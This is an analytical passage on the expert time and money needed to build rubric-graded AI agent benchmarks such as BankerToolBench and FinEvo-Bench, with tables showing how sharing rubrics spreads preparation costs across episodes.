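Preparing some benchmarks takes far more expert time than doing their tasks. The 172 bankers who created BankerToolBench's tasks worked more than 5,700 hours, or 57 per task. A banker takes 5 hours on average to do one task, so doing all of them accounts for only about 500 of those hours. Lau and colleagues write that bankers spent thousands of hours on the rubrics. At least four bankers worked on each task, and two final reviewers had to accept it.

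At $100 an hour, the 5,700 hours would cost $570,000, or $211 for each of the 2,700 episodes in the main experiment. That is over 400 times the price of the model judge. Each banker also had to pass an assessment and complete a day of training on writing rubrics. If the 5,700 hours don't include that training, it would add about 1,400 hours, or $140,000.

Sharing a rubric between tasks reduces the preparation. *FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 120 finance tasks in 20 groups, such as reviewing a company's financial statements or calculating an insurance payout. The six tasks in each group follow the same professional procedure and share one rubric, which one expert drafted and another tested on all six.

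Building the whole benchmark took about 1,200 person-hours, or 10 per task. This includes selecting cases, removing identifying details, preparing input files and writing reference answers, so the rubrics alone took less. Sharing rubrics can't explain all of the difference from BankerToolBench's 57 hours, because the tasks and the review process differ too.

| Benchmark | Preparation per task | Cost per task at $100 an hour |
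|---|---|---|
| FinEvo-Bench | 10 h | $1,000 |
| BankerToolBench | 57 h | $5,700 |
| PaperBench (rubric and clarifications only) | "many tens of hours", taken as 60 | $6,000 |

MBABench-2.0 uses one list of 129 criteria for all its tasks. Ninety-three of them, such as a ban on typing numbers directly into formulas, apply to every task. For each new task, someone only has to decide which of the other 36 apply.

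Each task still needs its own correct answers. In one of them, the agent has to build a company's financial statements for every day over ten years, then use them to answer 130 questions. Poeltl and colleagues estimate that a person would need about nine hours to build the model. Once an expert has produced the correct answers, a program can compare them with an agent's answers at almost no cost, however many agents attempt the task. The experts do their work before the grading starts, and F rises while nRp falls. (A model judge still has to assess most of the other criteria, such as whether the row labels are clear.)

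GDPval also had substantial fixed costs, though Patwardhan and colleagues don't give a total. Experts had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz before they could take part. The 1,320 tasks in the full benchmark then went through an average of five human reviews each. If each review took an hour, the reviews alone would have taken 6,600 hours.

### How sharing a rubric lowers the cost

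FinEvo-Bench's 1,200 hours work out to 60 hours for each group of six tasks, or $6,000 at $100 an hour. The table shows the cost per episode if a human grader takes an hour and a model judge costs 50 cents. The $100 rate and the 50-cent price are assumptions, not figures from the study.

| Episodes sharing the preparation | Preparation per episode | Total with a human grader | Total with a model judge |
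|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 | $6,100 | $6,000.50 |
| 6 | $1,000 | $1,100 | $1,000.50 |
| 60 | $100 | $200 | $100.50 |
| 144 | $42 | $142 | $42 |
| 1,000 | $6 | $106 | $6.50 |
| 12,000 | $0.50 | $100.50 | $1.00 |

The row for 144 episodes matches the main experiment. Deng and colleagues tested four agents on each of the six tasks, three times with experience from earlier tasks and three times without it, which makes 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144 episodes per group.

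With a human grader, the total cost of grading equals the cost of preparation at 60 episodes, and after a few hundred episodes preparation is a small part of the total. With a model judge, the two costs are equal only at 12,000 episodes. Below that number, most of the money goes to the experts who prepare the tasks and rubrics, so a developer would save more by reusing rubrics than by finding a cheaper judge.

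The table leaves out the cost of checking the model judge against people. In FinEvo-Bench, a financial expert scored 120 deliverables for this purpose, six per group. At an hour each, that would add $600 per group, or about $4 for each of the 144 episodes, which is eight times the assumed price of the judge's grade.

A benchmark's owners also cannot reuse the same tasks forever, and each new batch adds to F. Models may train on public tasks, and a test stops being useful once every model passes it. Lau and colleagues have prepared extra private tasks to detect models that have overfitted to the public ones, and plan to use them to update the benchmark.

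A manager who receives a single report from an agent has nobody to share these costs with. Spending 60 hours on a rubric to save part of a two-hour review would make no sense. The manager also doesn't have to pay anyone to invent the task, so the cost is the review time multiplied by the reviewer's hourly pay. A firm that produces hundreds of similar reports a year could save time overall by writing a rubric. If the rubric took 20 hours to write and saved 15 minutes per review, the firm would recover the time after 80 reports.
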